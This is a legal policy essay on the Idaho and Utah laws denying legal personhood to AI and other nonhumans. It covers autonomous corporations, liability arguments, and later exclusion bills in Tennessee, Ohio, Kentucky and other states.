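Legislators in Idaho and Utah said little about AI, but both laws now come up regularly in arguments about it. Tyler Jaynes's *Personhood for artificial intelligence?* (2024) is subtitled "A cautionary tale from Idaho and Utah", and law firms list Idaho's statute among AI laws. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), by Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, treats the two laws as the start of a wave of "exclusion bills" in twelve states. Alexander, a specialist in citizenship law, and Caviola, a social scientist at Cambridge, write out of concern that AI might one day deserve some legal status, but they admit that AI was "almost an afterthought" in the early bills.

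### A company run by software

In a 2024 Idaho Law Review article about only the AI part of Idaho's law, Linda Halsey asks the state to repeal it. As Liebman summarizes her argument, some companies already use AI in both management and daily operations, and in an "autonomous corporation" AI runs the business. The corporation is a legal person, but Idaho denies personhood to the AI that makes its decisions. Halsey concludes that the ban "conflicts with corporate personhood".

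To judge whether there is a legal conflict, suppose a woman in Boise forms a corporation in 2025, puts $200,000 in its bank account and lets a program make every decision. The program rents an office in the company's name and later stops paying rent, so the landlord sues the company.

The landlord can win only if the company is a legal person, and it almost certainly is. The state's business statutes give corporations that status, and the ban does not make it depend on who or what makes their decisions. The founder formed the company after July 1, 2022, the date in the saving clause, but a court would very likely treat newer companies as protected too.

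The lease, the bank account and the debt all belong to this corporation, which the founder owns, so the program gets nothing in its own name. A lawyer might still argue that the corporation is only the program under another name, and that treating it as a person therefore amounts to granting personhood to AI. That argument would be harder to answer if the founder found a way to leave the corporation with no human owner.

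Idaho's ban applies to the program, which cannot own the $200,000 or be a defendant. But the program could not have done either before 2022, and the landlord does not need to sue it, so the case comes out the same way with or without the statute. Utah's law would give the same result, because a judge who enforced the lease would be recognizing only the company's personhood.

Idaho's ban also does not address whether a program may be a director or manager. If some other statute requires a director to be human, the founder would have to hold the post herself and approve whatever the program proposed. Alexander and Caviola note that none of the exclusion laws deals with companies run by nonpersons. They suggest that someone could set up such a company, which might provide evidence about how AI agents respond to legal incentives.

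"Conflicts" therefore overstates what the law does. But Halsey's argument does show that the policy is easy to get around, because Idaho bars AI from holding rights in its own name but lets it use many of the same rights on behalf of a company. Either repealing the ban or extending it would remove this inconsistency. A bill in Ohio takes the second approach and would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager.

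### Who gets to count

Liebman objects to much more than the AI provision. The two laws fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood, and he concludes that the term has no settled legal meaning. He thinks legislators made a political choice about who should matter legally, then presented it as a fact about what a person is.

He cites the votes as evidence. By his count, only five Republicans voted against the two bills and only three Democrats voted for them. He also counts 162 Republican votes in favor, which must be too high because the official tallies add up to 157 yes votes from both parties combined, but the split between the parties is still clear.

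Liebman also points out that corporations remain legal persons in both states, although the sponsors often talked as if only human beings could be persons. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, compares AI with embryos in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* and finds a similar inconsistency. Idaho's murder statute covers the killing of a human embryo, and Utah's homicide law covers the killing of an unborn child at any stage of development. Kalantry infers that legislators in both states use genetics as the test of personhood, which includes embryos and excludes AI but cannot explain why corporations are persons. Brooks told Kalantry that AI might eventually have humanlike features, but that "basic principles suggest they are not people".

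Wesley J. Smith, of the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, supports Utah's law in Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against “Nature Rights”*. He describes corporations as human associations that have rights because this makes business easier. On that view, only human beings and their associations can be persons, which excludes AI. The rule is coherent and would be hard to apply only if a company had no human owners or managers.

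Liebman is probably right that the laws record a political choice, but that is not much of an objection to them. If legal theory cannot settle what a person is, somebody has to choose, and elected legislators have a good claim to do it. Liebman grants that this position is credible in the abstract, but he argues that these two legislatures handled the question badly, relying on false examples such as the robot brothel, and that judges should therefore stop leaving questions of personhood to lawmakers. The hearings were often as poor as he says. But two poor debates are weak evidence about legislatures in general, and courts have almost no record on AI personhood to compare with theirs.

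### Deciding in advance

Alexander and Caviola think the bans' main effect is to stop judges from using the common law to recognize an AI as a person. They count this against the bans, but a supporter could make it the basis of the best case for banning AI personhood early. A judge hears one dispute between particular parties, but a ruling that a program is a person would affect many people who were not in court.

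Alexander and Caviola describe some possible effects of legal personhood for AI. A company could create huge numbers of digital persons by copying an AI, and if these could vote, the company might gain great political power. An AI that could own property and control companies might also accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. A legislature is better placed than a judge to weigh these effects.

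The other argument against AI personhood is that people should not be able to shift blame onto a machine. Kalantry makes this argument in detail. Kalantry agrees with Idaho and Utah that AI should not be a legal person now, though not with their reasons. Corporations shield the people behind them from liability, and personhood for AI could do the same for its developers. An injured person might then be able to sue only the AI, which has no assets of its own.

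Some scholars would require an AI to hold assets, insurance or a bond. Kalantry answers that developers might provide too little, especially since nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do. Another proposal would let courts reach the developer's assets, as they can reach the assets of people who use a corporation to commit fraud. But courts seldom do this even with corporations. Kalantry adds that developers who were safe from lawsuits would probably take more risks.

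Alexander and Caviola accept that personhood could reduce human accountability, but they also worry that an advanced AI agent might cause harm without any person or company being provably at fault. An agent that could lose its own money or its access to computing power would have a reason to obey the law, even if it felt nothing. They also think some AI systems may become conscious, in which case denying them any legal status could lead to abuse. They do not want personhood for today's language models, and they admit that nobody knows whether legal incentives would work on more advanced agents. For now, they prefer narrow bans, such as bans on AI voting or human-AI marriage.

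Much of this disagreement depends on whether there is always a human or company that the law can require to pay. If there is, making the AI a legal person adds little to a victim's chances of compensation and may reduce them. Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, could cover many cases in which nobody was negligent. Alexander and Caviola mention it as a possible solution for today's models but think agents raise harder questions.

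They also warn that bans can be difficult to undo. This concern is weaker for Idaho and Utah, because either legislature can change its law by an ordinary vote.

The argument about blame is a good reason not to make AI a legal person, but a weaker reason to pass a law like Idaho's or Utah's. Such a law stops a developer from telling the victim to sue the AI, but the developer can still say that the AI acted on its own and nobody was at fault. Kalantry describes a California law that forbids defendants in civil cases to argue that the AI acted autonomously.

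### Later bills

North Dakota was the next state after Idaho to take up the idea. As Liebman recounts, House Bill 1361 (2023) originally prohibited granting personhood "or any right personhood entails" to environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations or governmental entities. The first four items match the list in Idaho's abandoned first bill, which also lacked the word "nonhuman" before "animals", so the drafters probably copied it. They also added corporations, which Idaho had rewritten its bill to protect. The legislature then replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes, and the governor signed that version.

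Alexander and Caviola count North Dakota as one of four states that have enacted bans, along with Idaho, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman does not count it, and he has the stronger case, because North Dakota's law is a definition. It governs how judges read the word "person" in a statute, but does not by itself forbid a court to recognize a new kind of legal person under the common law.

Tennessee's law is also a definition, though its sponsors wrote it specifically to exclude AI. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025), it became law in April 2026 and provides that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or "any type of machine". Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, cites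 companies that had appointed AI chief executives, attempts to run chatbots for public office, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. It does not mention rivers or animals.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further than the Idaho and Utah laws. The bill defines AI, declares all AI systems "nonsentient", and would forbid AI to marry, own property or run a company. The owner or user would be responsible for any harm, and the developer or manufacturer could be liable if a defect caused the harm. Calling a system "aligned" would not excuse anyone from liability.

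Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the aim of Ohio's House Bill 469 as outlawing the defense "it wasn't me, the AI did it". The bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Thaddeus Claggett, has also given religious reasons. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists a campaigner from the Alliance for Secure AI and a representative of an AI company among the supporters who testified. Nichols, by contrast, had said that farmers brought the issue to her. The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in April 2026.

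Similar bills in Missouri and Wisconsin would also have declared AI nonsentient. Neither was among the four laws that Alexander and Caviola counted in September 2026, and they write that Wisconsin's "would have barred" AI from marrying or holding other rights. That month Representative Adrielle Camuel of Lexington, a Democrat, proposed a bill in Kentucky. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

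The motive for these bills has clearly shifted from nature and animals to AI. Liability is central in Ohio and prominent in Kentucky, but Tennessee's sponsors talked more about human dignity and AI taking over human roles. Nichols now gives similar reasons for Idaho's law. In an email to Kalantry, she wrote that it protected "individual accountability" and that personhood for AI could undermine rights that come from "the Creator". But the email is poor evidence of Nichols's motives in 2022, because Kalantry had asked about AI.

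The party divide that Liebman found may not apply to AI personhood either. He notes that the politics of AI personhood are still unclear. Tennessee's bill passed the House 93–2, so the vote cannot have split along party lines, and a Democrat is sponsoring Kentucky's bill. Some people who would not vote to deny legal rights to lakes seem to support bans limited to AI.

### Claims about the two laws

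As newer AI bills attract attention, people sometimes attribute their contents to the older laws. Paul, Weiss' *The Personhood Predicament*, a law firm's podcast page, lists Idaho's bill as "The AI Personhood Prohibition Act", although the bill's real title is "An Act Relating to Personhood". Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* says that the statute prohibits granting personhood to AI and leaves out the other things it covers. The summary in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, does the same for Utah. Both summaries are accurate about AI, the natural focus for a list of AI laws, but someone who read only them would think that both states had set out to regulate AI. Smith and Debele disagree about whether Utah's law was a good idea, but both understood it as a law against rights for nature.

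Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that Idaho's law "reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings". Both claims are wrong, because the law's saving clause preserves the personhood of corporations and cities, and the law does not limit legal rights to human beings.

The Idaho and Utah laws deny AI legal personhood but do not mention consciousness or sentience. A judge in either state could accept expert evidence that an AI was conscious, and would still have to refuse it legal personhood. Alexander and Caviola blur this distinction when they write that the main effect of the four enacted laws is to stop judges from recognizing AI "personhood or consciousness". The declarations that AI is nonsentient are in the Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills.

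The laws do not settle AI's moral status either. Utah's list covers elephants, weather and swimming pools, and hardly anyone thinks these have equal moral importance. Both states also still punish animal cruelty. Liebman comes close to equating legal personhood with moral status when he describes nonpersons as lacking "even the possibility of mattering enough to bear rights", but elsewhere in the same article he argues that animals in both states already have some rights.

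The laws also do not specify who pays when AI causes harm. Utah's definition of personhood includes legal obligations, so a Utah court probably could not order an AI to pay damages. But the law does not specify whether the owner, the user or the developer is liable instead, which Ohio's bill tries to do. An injured person in Utah or Idaho would have to rely on the state's rules about negligence and defective products.

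Neither law binds Congress or any other state. Idaho's applies "in the state of Idaho", and Utah's covers only Utah's public bodies. Congress could still make an AI a legal person under federal law, and another state could do so under its own. Smith seems to understand this, since he urged Congress and the 46 states that had not restricted nature's rights to pass similar laws.
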